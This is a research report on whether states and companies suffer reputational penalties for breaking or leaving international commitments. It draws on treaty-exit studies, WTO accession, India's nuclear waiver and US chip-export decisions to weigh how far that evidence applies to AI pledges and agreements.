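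For each exit, Schmidt compared the treaty's members with similar states outside it. To measure cooperation, Schmidt counted how many of the leaver's existing treaties each state ratified per year. As an invented example, suppose members ratified 2.0 such treaties a year before the exit and 1.7 afterwards, while outsiders went from 2.0 to 1.9. The estimated effect would be 0.2 fewer treaties a year, which is the members' fall of 0.3 minus the outsiders' fall of 0.1. Subtracting the outsiders' change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a worldwide decline in treaty-making.

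After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it over the next seven years. The gap was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this comes to 339 ratifications over seven years instead of 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. Members also had not begun to ratify fewer treaties with the leaver in the two years before the exit, as they might have if the exit were only a symptom of worsening relations.

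After a state left a treaty in any field, the other members ratified fewer treaties with it in that field. When the treaty was economic or security-related, they also ratified fewer environmental and human rights treaties with it. Leaving an environmental or human rights treaty had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and some of that effect may have begun before the exit. Schmidt's explanation is that leaving a trade agreement directly harms the other members, while leaving an environmental one spreads the harm thinly over everybody.

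This is some of the best evidence for spillover, but the spillover shrank when Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both groups of fields. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the findings about security rest mainly on economic cases. The register also leaves out states that stop complying without filing a notice, and it counts trivial and important treaties equally.

It is also doubtful that the lost cooperation was a reputational penalty. Withdrawals are public, so if they revealed that a state was unreliable, outsiders should have become more cautious too. Schmidt concludes that exit damages relationships and that governments react to what they have experienced themselves. The case Schmidt studied most closely fits this explanation better than a reputational one in which leaving reveals how little a state values the partners it left, giving them a reason for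 caution that outsiders don't have.

In March 1966, France announced that it was leaving the NATO agreement on allied forces stationed abroad. The announcement was expected, as President Charles de Gaulle had promised to leave and NATO had been preparing since 1965. In Guzman's model, conduct that everyone expected should not damage a state's reputation. The allies were angry anyway. When de Gaulle said that American troops must go, Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, asked, "Does that include the dead Americans in military cemeteries as well?" President Lyndon Johnson forbade reprisals, but senior American and West German officials pressed for tougher terms in the talks that followed to punish France. Western-aligned states outside NATO stayed quiet, and the Soviet ambassador said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France.

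Other members reduced their cooperation further when the exit was more public, as when a major power left, the treaty had at least 20 members, or the state left an international organisation rather than just a treaty. The result for major powers is some evidence against the view that strong states can leave agreements with little consequence. It doesn't show that they suffer more overall, since they may also have enough cooperation from other states to withstand losing more of it.

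von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, studied 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. They found that leaving is typically a strategic and costly move, and that states often use it to press for reform. It is often temporary as well. In the United Nations University brief, they advise the remaining members to stay open to a return, because leavers often come back when the organisation changes, politics at home shifts or the costs of leaving become clear.

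von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals generally do not end an organisation, although the departure of a founding member can hasten its end. An organisation seems more likely to survive when an economically powerful state leaves, often because the organisation reforms or the state returns. This weakens the deterrent to leaving, since a powerful state may expect to leave, win concessions and rejoin.

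Unlike states that withdraw, states that an organisation suspends for breaking its rules did not choose to go. In separate work on these suspensions, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report reputational consequences, which are stronger for economically weaker states, democracies, and regimes that mix democracy with autocracy. Yet suspension alone had no effect on how democratic the country was or on its risk of civil war, so losing reputation did not necessarily lead a state to reform.

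### How accused states defend themselves

When a state withdraws from an agreement, it is clear who did what, but a government accused of a breach usually gives its own account of events. According to Morse and Pratt, before a breach harms a state's reputation, someone has to identify the violation and tell those who can impose a penalty. These audiences then have to hold the state responsible, expect worse conduct from it in future, and treat it differently. The accused state can try to interrupt this process in two stages.

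In the first stage, the state contests responsibility. It can claim to be the victim of a false report or a biased monitor. When the World Anti-Doping Agency accused Russia in 2015 of running a state doping programme, Russian officials called the charges baseless and said that the agency's chairman was acting at the behest of Western states. Or the state can admit the violation but call it an accident, saying that it lacked the capacity to comply, that another rule required the opposite, or that somebody else was to blame.

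In December 2001, Sweden sent two asylum seekers to Egypt, where the authorities repeatedly tortured them. International law forbids sending people to a country where they face a real risk of torture, and the UN Human Rights Committee found that Sweden had violated its obligations. Sweden largely accepted the findings but put most of the blame on Egypt. Its officials said that they had obtained assurances beforehand and visited the prisoners, and that Egypt had misled them. Kyrgyzstan, which sent asylum seekers to Uzbekistan in 2006 with similar results, argued instead that its membership of a regional security organisation had obliged it to hand them over.

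Morse and Pratt expect an accused state's choice of defense to depend on how much it values the arrangement it is accused of violating. Calling the monitor biased damages the arrangement, so a state that benefits from it will prefer to say the violation was an accident. They compare Sweden and Israel, both democracies accused of violating the rules on torture. The two countries were invested in those rules to different degrees and deflected responsibility in different ways.

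If the first defence fails, the state tries to limit what others conclude about its future conduct. It can play down the violation, for example by pointing to a security emergency that is unlikely to recur. Or it can recommit to the rules by apologising, tightening its procedures or compensating the victims. Morse and Pratt expect governments to choose this more demanding course mainly when the violation has become an issue at home and threatens their political survival.

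The two main cases illustrate the theory and suggest that a good reputation can help a state escape blame for a breach, but they can't show how often such defences work. European governments often defend an extradition by citing improvements in the receiving country's human rights record, and their own records make this argument believable. Russia and Morocco never used it in the cases Morse and Pratt collected.

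A government that broke an AI agreement could easily make these defences. If its laboratory trained a forbidden model, it could say that the laboratory had deceived it, that its inspectors lacked the expertise to notice, or that its duty to an ally came first. Each claim might be true, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

### Does the damage follow the leader or the country?

The limited statistical evidence supports Blandford's doubt that a new government can easily repair the damage its predecessor did. Schmidt found that leaving a treaty had about the same effect whether or not the state later changed its leader. France was an exception. NATO members' cooperation with it stayed low until de Gaulle died in 1970 and was back to its old level by 1972.

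Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reached a similar conclusion about a reputation for resolve, or readiness to stand firm in a confrontation. In the past disputes they studied, countries that gave in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to be challenged again. Both the original opponent and other countries became bolder, and the effect persisted after a new leader took office. Outsiders learned from what they saw, unlike in Schmidt's data. One possible reason is that any country can take advantage of a weak opponent, but it can easily ignore a treaty it was never party to.

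Other researchers disagree about resolve. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain examined American crises since the Second World War and found that the success of a threat did not depend on whether the United States had carried out earlier ones. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that this method misses much of reputation's effect. If Argentina had thought Britain resolute in 1982, it might never have invaded the Falkland Islands, and there would have been no crisis to study. This selection bias would make reputation look weaker than it is, whereas in the IMF case it could make reputation look stronger.

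Resolve also differs from compliance, because a government can show resolve by refusing to give way over an agreement it is breaking. Leaders vary in how much they care about reputation. Jimmy Carter resisted his adviser's calls to fight for America's reputation, while Bill Clinton often invoked reputation in crises. A study that averages over many governments may therefore be little help in predicting how the next one will weigh its reputation.

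Leaders can also acquire a reputation abroad from what they do at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that foreigners can judge from a domestic decision how a leader will act in an international crisis, if the costs at stake are similar and the issue is prominent enough compared with foreign policy. They tested this partly with conjoint experiments, in which people judge descriptions that vary in several respects at once, so researchers can isolate the effect of each. Many domestic choices had a significant effect, and some evidence suggested that certain ones mattered as much as having fought in an earlier crisis.

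A president who forced a powerful AI company to stop a profitable project might therefore gain a reputation abroad for toughness. It is unclear whether foreign governments would also expect that president to keep an AI treaty, because Goldfien and colleagues studied behaviour in crises. Judgements in an experiment may also differ from those of a foreign ministry that has dealt with the leader for years.

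### How far the evidence carries over to AI

These studies mostly come from fields where d, the chance that others recognise a breach in the compliance condition, is fairly high, so their results are likely to overstate the penalty for a hidden AI breach. When a state defaults on a debt, the lender knows how much was due and when, and that it was not paid. IMF members' payment restrictions appear in published data, and a state that leaves a treaty normally files a notice. Many AI breaches would be neither visible nor tied to a clear date. A forbidden training run could take place inside an ordinary data centre, and if a developer has promised "adequate" testing, there may be no particular day on which it broke that promise.

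Cases outside AI are a better guide to open withdrawals. If a state publicly left an AI treaty, Schmidt's findings suggest that the remaining members would cooperate with it somewhat less for several years, even if it followed the exit rules, and that other states would hardly react. The effect would probably spread further if the treaty dealt with chip sales than with catastrophic risks that everyone shares. There is less evidence about looser arrangements. Good Authority's definition of exit from international organisations excludes informal groups, treaties without a permanent headquarters and the Paris climate agreement, so it would not cover leaving a joint declaration on AI either.

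The audience also differs. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has reason to notice the breach and respond. Simmons's market mechanism likewise depends on investors who want the promise kept. The IMF data don't show what happens when investors would prefer the promise broken, as some investors in AI companies might.

Her finding about neighbours probably carries over to AI. If one developer drops a safeguard while its rivals keep theirs, observers learn something about that developer, but if they all drop it in the same year, each can blame the race. The choice of partners is different, though. The IMF had well over a hundred members, so investors could usually find a better-behaved country elsewhere. Only a few states and companies can build the most advanced AI, so a partner that wants access to it may have nowhere else to go.

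Nearly all of this research is about states. Companies can go bankrupt, change owners or lose their staff to a competitor within months, so the size and timing of their losses could be quite different. Of this research, Morse and Pratt's account of excuses should fit companies best, since its first stage comes from research on how corporations handle public relations crises.

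## Do states' AI commitments affect their access to trade, science and security arrangements?

No documented case shows a state gaining or losing access to an arrangement because of how well it kept an AI commitment. The closest case is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which gave the United States security assurances about advanced AI chips and later got easier access to them. But the UAE is also a military partner and a very large investor, and either could explain the change.

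A case counts as evidence only if the state made a commitment and kept or broke it, and its standing then changed because trust in it had changed. The role of trust is the hardest part to establish, because those who control access also favour allies, give way to partners with bargaining power, and withhold access to force a change of policy. Most of the AI cases don't meet the first condition, because the state had made no relevant commitment.

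### How gatekeepers weighed records before AI

The GATT's archives record when each country asked to join, so researchers can see who got in quickly. In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf used them to study applications to the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), between 1948 and 2014. They found that openness to trade had no consistent effect on how soon countries joined. Open economies should have joined sooner if members had mainly been looking for committed free traders. Countries applied sooner if they were democracies, had allies among the members, or voted like the United States at the UN.

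Countries more politically aligned with the United States also tended to have shorter negotiations. Among 80 countries that had to negotiate their entry, each extra point of similarity to American voting, on a scale from −100 to 100, was associated with a 1.1% higher chance of finishing in a given year. Bulgaria averaged about −44 in the early 1980s, and Bolivia about −6 over the four decades to 1987. By this estimate, a country scoring 38 points higher, the difference between those averages, would be about 1.5 times as likely to finish in any given year (1.011³⁸ ≈ 1.5).

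Individual cases fit this pattern. South Korea, an American ally with high tariffs and export subsidies, joined in 1967 after only three meetings of the group examining its application. Poland joined the same year and kept its non-market economy, at a time when Washington hoped to loosen Poland's ties to Moscow. Bulgaria, which was closer to Moscow, applied in 1986 and waited until 1990 for its talks to begin. Members suspended China's talks after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, although it broke no trade promise.

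The United States blocked Iran's application to join the World Trade Organization for years, then joined Europe in letting talks start in 2005 to encourage Iran in nuclear negotiations. European governments warned that this progress would be "jeopardized" if Iran moved away from a nuclear agreement reached in Paris. They were threatening a linkage penalty, since they wanted to hold Iran to its nuclear promises and were not worried about its tariffs.

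So politics weighs heavily in WTO accession. But Davis and Wilf's main models don't measure whether applicants had kept earlier promises, so their results don't rule out that a good record helps. Political alignment may even be a partial proxy for trust, if governments more readily believe countries that usually side with them. In *Who Joins the Club?*, Davis (2025) extends the argument to international organisations generally, where she thinks strategic alignment with powerful states matters more than technical qualifications.

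India's 2008 nuclear trade waiver is better evidence of how a state's record affects its access, because the states that granted the waiver wrote down their reasons. In the 1950s the United States sent India heavy water and Canada provided reactor technology, both for peaceful use. India used this help to develop the nuclear explosive it tested in 1974. Warburg (2012), in *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads*, calls this the most egregious abuse of peaceful nuclear assistance. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not breach it, and India described the test as a peaceful explosion.

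Suppliers responded to the misuse by limiting nuclear trade. A 1978 American law required countries seeking US nuclear technology to open all their nuclear materials to international inspection, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricted sales to India. By Downs and Jones's test, this looks more like distrust than coercion, because the suppliers limited the trade in which another misuse would have hurt them most.

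The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its restrictions in September 2008. The group's *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008) lists seven steps that India had taken or promised, and bases the waiver on these "commitments and actions". For example, India was already withholding enrichment technology from countries that lacked it, and it promised to accept stricter inspections of its civilian sites. India's prime minister, Singh (2008), called the decision a recognition of the country's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

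The talks suggest that the promises had some effect. According to Pacific Forum (2019), seven countries were still holding out at the end of the first day. By the next morning, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had publicly restated the country's commitments, including its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. The group then adopted the waiver, originally an American draft, by consensus (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). But the holdouts may simply have needed a respectable reason to give in. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) described the group as succumbing to "enormous pressure".

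Warburg also describes political motives on the American side. President George W. Bush wanted a democratic counterweight to China and more allies in South Asia after the September 11 attacks, and American companies hoped for reactor sales worth up to $150 billion. Few US strategists argued that the deal would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Critics complained that it might reward India merely for endorsing export standards it had long followed in its own interest. If the critics were right, India's increased value to Washington would explain the deal's timing better than changes in its export record.

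The record probably still mattered, because reluctant governments could cite it to justify agreeing. Pakistan wanted a similar exception, but Washington did not grant one. Pakistan had a much worse record, since the network of its scientist A.Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad, but it was also less useful against China. The comparison therefore can't show whether Pakistan's record or its lower strategic value explains the different treatment.

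### Chips in return for security assurances

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may buy the most advanced American AI chips. Its main worry about sales to the Gulf is that the chips could end up in China or be used from there.

The UAE's leading AI company, G42, tried to address this worry with security measures that Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes as "gold-standard". At first these were not enough. While G42's licences were still pending, the United States approved exports to American companies operating in the UAE, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return.

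G42 got its own approval in November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain was only about six months old, so it had little record of keeping promises, yet it got the same allowance as G42. Both governments had recently signed AI partnerships with Washington, and the department presented the sales as a way to promote American dominance in AI.

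Trust may have mattered more afterwards. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged G42's progress in building a secure computing environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In July, BIS let UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without individual licences.

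BIS explained its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It recognised the UAE's commitment to effective export controls and called it a regional leader in applying them. It also cited the UAE's help in a recent American military operation, its status as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Because all of these factors favoured the UAE, the rule can't show whether the country would have got the same terms with a weaker compliance record or less wealth.

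The terms suggest that nationality mattered a great deal. Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, got wider access with no expiry date. G42 and Core42 lose their automatic approval on 6 April 2027, and would then have to apply to keep it, unless they become US companies or BIS decides otherwise. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. If compliance had been the main concern, BIS could have made renewal depend on a clean inspection.

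Other UAE companies can apply for certain licence exemptions under the same rule, and BIS promises to consider their "compliance capabilities and track record" along with US security and foreign policy interests. This is the most explicit official link between a track record and AI-related access in any of these cases. But it covers only companies and their handling of controlled goods, so a company could have an excellent record and still test its AI models carelessly.

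Outsiders also can't easily tell whether G42 kept its commitments. The Commerce Department announced that it had set security conditions but did not say what they were, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making them public. If they stay private, good conduct can improve G42's reputation with American officials, but other governments have to rely on those officials' account of it.

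An earlier American policy would have tied access to promises more directly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, were largely shut out. A government in the middle tier could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones.

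Nobody found out whether this worked. Morgan Lewis reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, and that a senior official told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned a replacement. The regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement, which BIS enforces only for some destinations, so the rule has not been fully repealed. Countries in the middle tier escaped their limits because the US administration changed, regardless of what they had promised or done.

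### Companies on the blacklist

In November 2026 the Commerce Department put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse it. Six are linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, and the seventh is a subsidiary of China's Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American investigators had suspected Megaspeed of routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China.

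Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim that any diversion had occurred. BIS acted because of a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. This resembles a reputational penalty, since officials refused to deal with the companies because of how they expected the companies to behave. But the expectation concerned compliance with export law, not an AI pledge. The listing also applies only to the companies. Singaporean officials had joined the Americans in inspecting Megaspeed's site, which may have helped keep any distrust from extending to Singapore.

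The United States has also held back from blacklisting companies that its own officials considered dangerous. An interagency committee approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others to the Entity List in 2025, according to a Reuters report summarised in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). They were still not on the list by June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

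A government can distrust a foreign company or state and still leave its access unrestricted if it fears retaliation. The absence of a penalty in the other cases is therefore weak evidence that trust has survived.

### AI clauses in economic agreements

AI commitments could carry more force in a trade agreement, because a member that broke them would risk its other benefits under that agreement. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has been working on such a pact for digital trade. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes it as the first trade pact that will require trusted data flows, shared facilities for testing AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models.

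There is no documented case of a member losing trade terms for breaking such a clause. What a state risks by breaking a clause would also depend on the clause's wording and on how the other members are allowed to respond. A duty to have "common safeguards" is hard to enforce if nobody has agreed what a safeguard must achieve. If members can respond only by holding consultations, a state that breaks the clause risks little more than it would by breaking a stand-alone pledge.

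The ITU report also describes two wider agreements. The G7's voluntary code for AI developers, which 49 jurisdictions have endorsed, calls for risk assessments and public reports on frontier systems. The Council of Europe's AI convention is meant to create legal duties on human rights and democracy. Neither gives its supporters any benefit the others could withdraw that is as valuable as chips or tariff cuts.

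### Safety institutes and research ties

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study how to make them safer. The founders did not choose each other based on who had kept earlier AI promises, few of which were old enough to check. Membership could in principle be used to reward good conduct, since members share research and run tests together.

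The network also seems to tolerate changes of direction. In June 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission toward competitiveness. Some partners may have regretted the change, but the United States stayed in the network. If partners had excluded it, they would have lost access to the government closest to most of the leading AI companies. This resembles Brewster's problem of needing the violator, although the United States had not violated anything.

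China was not among the network's founders, although it had signed the declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. Nothing suggests that a broken promise kept it out. Rivalry with the United States is a simpler explanation, and China also had no single national institute to send. It now has the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. If the network admitted the association while China's record on AI promises stayed the same, that would be further evidence that politics and organisation matter more than that record.

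Research ties between the United States and China have also narrowed. The two countries first signed a science and technology agreement in 1979. When they renewed it in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the United States stressed that it would not help to develop critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. American critics had complained of technology theft and one-sided access to data, so a loss of trust probably contributed. But their complaints covered decades of research in many fields, and no broken AI commitment was prominent among them. The United States might also have kept AI out of the agreement because it saw China as a military rival, even if China had an excellent record of compliance.

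### The refusals in Paris

At the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough.

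Neither country appears to have lost access to anything as a result, and both remained in the network of safety institutes. Signing did not bring China any visible benefit either, as it still couldn't buy the best American chips or join the network.

This was to be expected, because the declaration gave its signers no market, licence or membership to deny to others. The two countries that refused to sign were also among those that others would least want to exclude, since the United States has most of the leading AI companies and the United Kingdom has one of the strongest government institutes for testing their models.

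Refusing to sign the declaration, like staying out of the 2026 Paris Call, broke no commitment, so other governments learned nothing from it about how reliably the two countries keep their promises.

A government may even refuse to sign because it takes its compliance reputation seriously. Brewster expected some governments to stay out of treaties they might fail to keep. A government that signs only what it intends to do gives its partners more reason to believe it the next time it signs. The British objection about unclear wording fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a wish to stay close to Washington.

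Paris therefore does not show that states can break AI promises without consequences. Evidence of that would be a state that signed a declaration, clearly acted against it, and kept its standing with governments that had noticed and could respond.

### The distillation accusation

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from models such as Claude and GPT. They allegedly used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks, and teams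 of developers shared premium subscriptions.

If this is true, the companies broke the American developers' terms of use, but it is much less clear that anyone broke a state's or company's public AI commitment. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these as promises to assess models before release, keep testing them and deal with security vulnerabilities. A company could keep all of these promises and still distil a competitor's model.

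The three agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but that does not show that the government had promised to prevent them. The nearest promise is probably a general one from 2015, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by cyber means for commercial gain. To show that China broke that promise, the United States would have to establish that Beijing supported the campaigns and that collecting a model's answers through disguised accounts counts as theft, and both points are open to dispute.

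ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry added that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The accused governments that Morse and Pratt describe mostly deny responsibility or call a violation an accident. The commerce ministry has a stronger defence, because it denies that there is any rule to violate. Other governments have no agreed standard for deciding who is right.

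The agencies' recommendations were largely defensive. They advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data would be worth less. In Downs and Jones's terms, this looks like self-protection by people who expect the copying to continue. But several American developers had restricted access from China before the accusation, so there was already little trust to lose. The dispute had not ended diplomacy. The day after the accusation, ABC News still expected AI governance to come up when President Trump and Xi held talks planned for later that month.

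If China and the United States promised to stop companies in their countries from distilling each other's models without permission, a later campaign by companies in either country could damage that country's reputation for compliance. Investigators would still have to trace the accounts to particular companies and show that the government had failed to act.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

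The proposal does not appear to break any AI commitment. Chinese officials often call for open AI development, as Mao Ning did when she rejected the distillation accusation, but this general aspiration does not oblige China to export any particular model. General trade rules might limit some export restrictions, although governments can often invoke national security exceptions.

Here China is the one controlling access, and its motives are as mixed as Washington's. Its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures in September if the United States took action against Chinese AI companies over distillation. If the controls are meant as leverage, China would be cutting off a country's access to its technology to put pressure on that country, whatever the country's record of keeping promises. If Beijing mainly wants to prevent misuse, a buyer's record could matter, and how officials grant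 licences under the final rules should give some indication of whether it does. For instance, they might treat two equally friendly countries differently because one had previously passed on restricted technology.

The draft could also lead foreign companies to rely less on Chinese models. Companies that build products on these models now know that Beijing may restrict future versions, and some may keep an American or European alternative ready. Chinese developers would then lose business even though China had broken no promise.

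## Can a vague, voluntary pledge put a reputation at stake?

Most AI promises so far are voluntary and many are also vague, but these are separate weaknesses. A pledge is vague if informed people could disagree about whether a given act breaks it. A company's promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is fairly precise, even though it is voluntary. Many treaty clauses are vague despite being binding.

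The evidence suggests that a voluntary pledge can put a reputation at stake, and that vagueness probably reduces the stake more than the lack of legal force does. People can hold a broken promise against a company even if no court would enforce it, but only if they can tell that the company broke it.

### Is there anything to break?

On one view, a party with no clear duty can't commit a recognisable breach, so it has nothing at stake. Zimmermann (2025), in *Self-Presentation in International Law*, points out that theories of compliance assume rules separate lawful from unlawful conduct. If rules don't do this, he asks, "what is there to comply with?" Guzman's 2008 definition of compliance reputation also covers only legal obligations, so a broken voluntary pledge would not count.

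The political scientist Charles Lipson took a milder position in 1991, arguing that a treaty is a conspicuous way for a government to give its word, and that governments sometimes choose informal agreements because they want to stake less on them. Informal agreements are also quicker to make and easier to change. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a briefing on AI governance, notes that non-binding arrangements have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, which makes participants easier to attract. The additional participants may be those least willing to be held to a commitment.

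The opposing view is that a public promise raises expectations whatever its legal form, and that a party which disappoints them will be trusted less. Guzman himself moved towards this view in a 2010 article with Timothy Meyer, which placed non-binding promises on a spectrum that runs up to full treaties. They also argued that governments might prefer a smaller penalty, because the injured party doesn't gain the reputation that the violator loses, so a severe penalty is partly waste. Governments may accept a few more breaches in exchange for smaller losses from each one. This argument is least convincing where one breach could do enormous harm to others, which is what many people fear from advanced AI.

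The compliance condition helps to show where the two views differ. In it, d is the chance that others recognise a breach, which equals the chance that they see the conduct times the chance that they then call it a breach. In the earlier invented example, the loss is 180 if every partner reacts, and the gain from breach is 100. Suppose also that outsiders have an 80% chance of seeing the conduct. If the wording is clear enough that they would then call it a breach 90% of the time, the expected loss is about 130 (0.8 × 0.9 × 180), which exceeds the gain, so the promise is kept. If they would call it a breach only half the time, the expected loss falls to 72 and the promise is broken.

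A treaty and a pledge could be equally voluntary. Legal form might still matter if, as Lipson expected, partners react more strongly to a broken treaty than to a broken pledge, but that effect would be separate from whether the promise was voluntary.

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal similarly separated three respects in which an arrangement can be "hard" or "soft": how far it legally obliges its members, how precise its rules are, and whether members have delegated interpretation of the rules to someone else. The lack of delegation is a particular problem for AI pledges, because the company that made the promise usually also decides what it means.

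### Interpreting a promise in public

Zimmermann argues that parties manage their reputations through the interpretations they choose. In 2010 Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, had to decide whether a human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applied to American conduct abroad. Each member owes duties to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which could mean people who meet both conditions or either one. Koh examined the treaty's wording, purpose and negotiating history, but they did not settle the matter. He then argued that accepting some duties abroad would have "a salutary effect on our international reputation".

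Koh seems to have been thinking of America's reputation as a defender of human rights, which is closer to a reputation for good citizenship than to one for compliance. But on Zimmermann's account, the choice of an interpretation also affects compliance later. A state that wants to keep the image it has projected must stick to its interpretation of the rule. Interpreters who want to be well regarded also often settle, as a community, on one reading or a few, and it becomes clear which conduct breaks the rule only after they do.

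If this is right, a company that publicly explains how it interprets a vague pledge gives up some of the excuses it would keep by staying silent. AI pledges have also had little time to acquire settled meanings. The UN Human Rights Committee and the International Court of Justice had both accepted that the treaty could apply abroad, but AI pledges have no equivalent bodies to interpret them.

Precise wording doesn't completely solve the problem either. Zimmermann quotes the legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, who thinks a competent lawyer can defend any course of action, "including deviation from a clear rule". But a strained argument probably persuades fewer people, and reputation depends on what people believe.

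### Do people care about promises without penalties?

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target for cutting emissions and has no penalty for missing it. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, tested whether such a target affects what Americans want their government to do. In late 2018 they surveyed 2,230 adults, asking some to imagine a future in which the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years, and others to imagine one in which it had refused to join.

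Everyone then compared policies. Without a pledge, 64% preferred a law that would cut emissions by 25%, at $32 a month per household, to no new law. With the pledge, 78% did. The pledge had a larger effect when the alternative was a law that would cut emissions by 10% for $10 a month, raising support for the 25% cut from 36% to 65%. It made no real difference to the choice between the 10% cut and no new law, presumably because both would have broken the pledge.

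Tingley and Tomz also told some participants, chosen at random, that the agreement had no legal or economic penalties, but this made no difference to the answers. They suggest that most people may have assumed the agreement was voluntary anyway, thought it wrong to break a promise whatever the consequences, or expected a breach to have serious consequences even though the agreement specified none. If the first explanation is right, the result is weak evidence against Lipson, because both groups had the same kind of agreement in mind.

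Even with a pledge, people's support depended on the cost. A second experiment, with 1,574 people, varied the cost of the 25% cut. At $64 a month, the pledge raised the share who preferred the 25% cut to the 10% cut from 27% to 63%. At $128, the share rose from 19% to 45%, still a minority. Voters might likewise urge a government to keep an AI pledge that costs them a little but not one they think costs them a lot.

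These experiments are good evidence about voluntary pledges that are precise but offer little about vague ones, because the pledge was a number and the researchers told participants which policies would honour or violate it. The experiments also measured what citizens wanted their own government to do, rather than whether outsiders would trust that government less after a breach.

In the second set of experiments, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had pledged a 25% cut and then made a cut of 25%, 5% or nothing. Half of them also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The rest had to notice any shortfall for themselves.

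| What the government did after pledging a 25% cut | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

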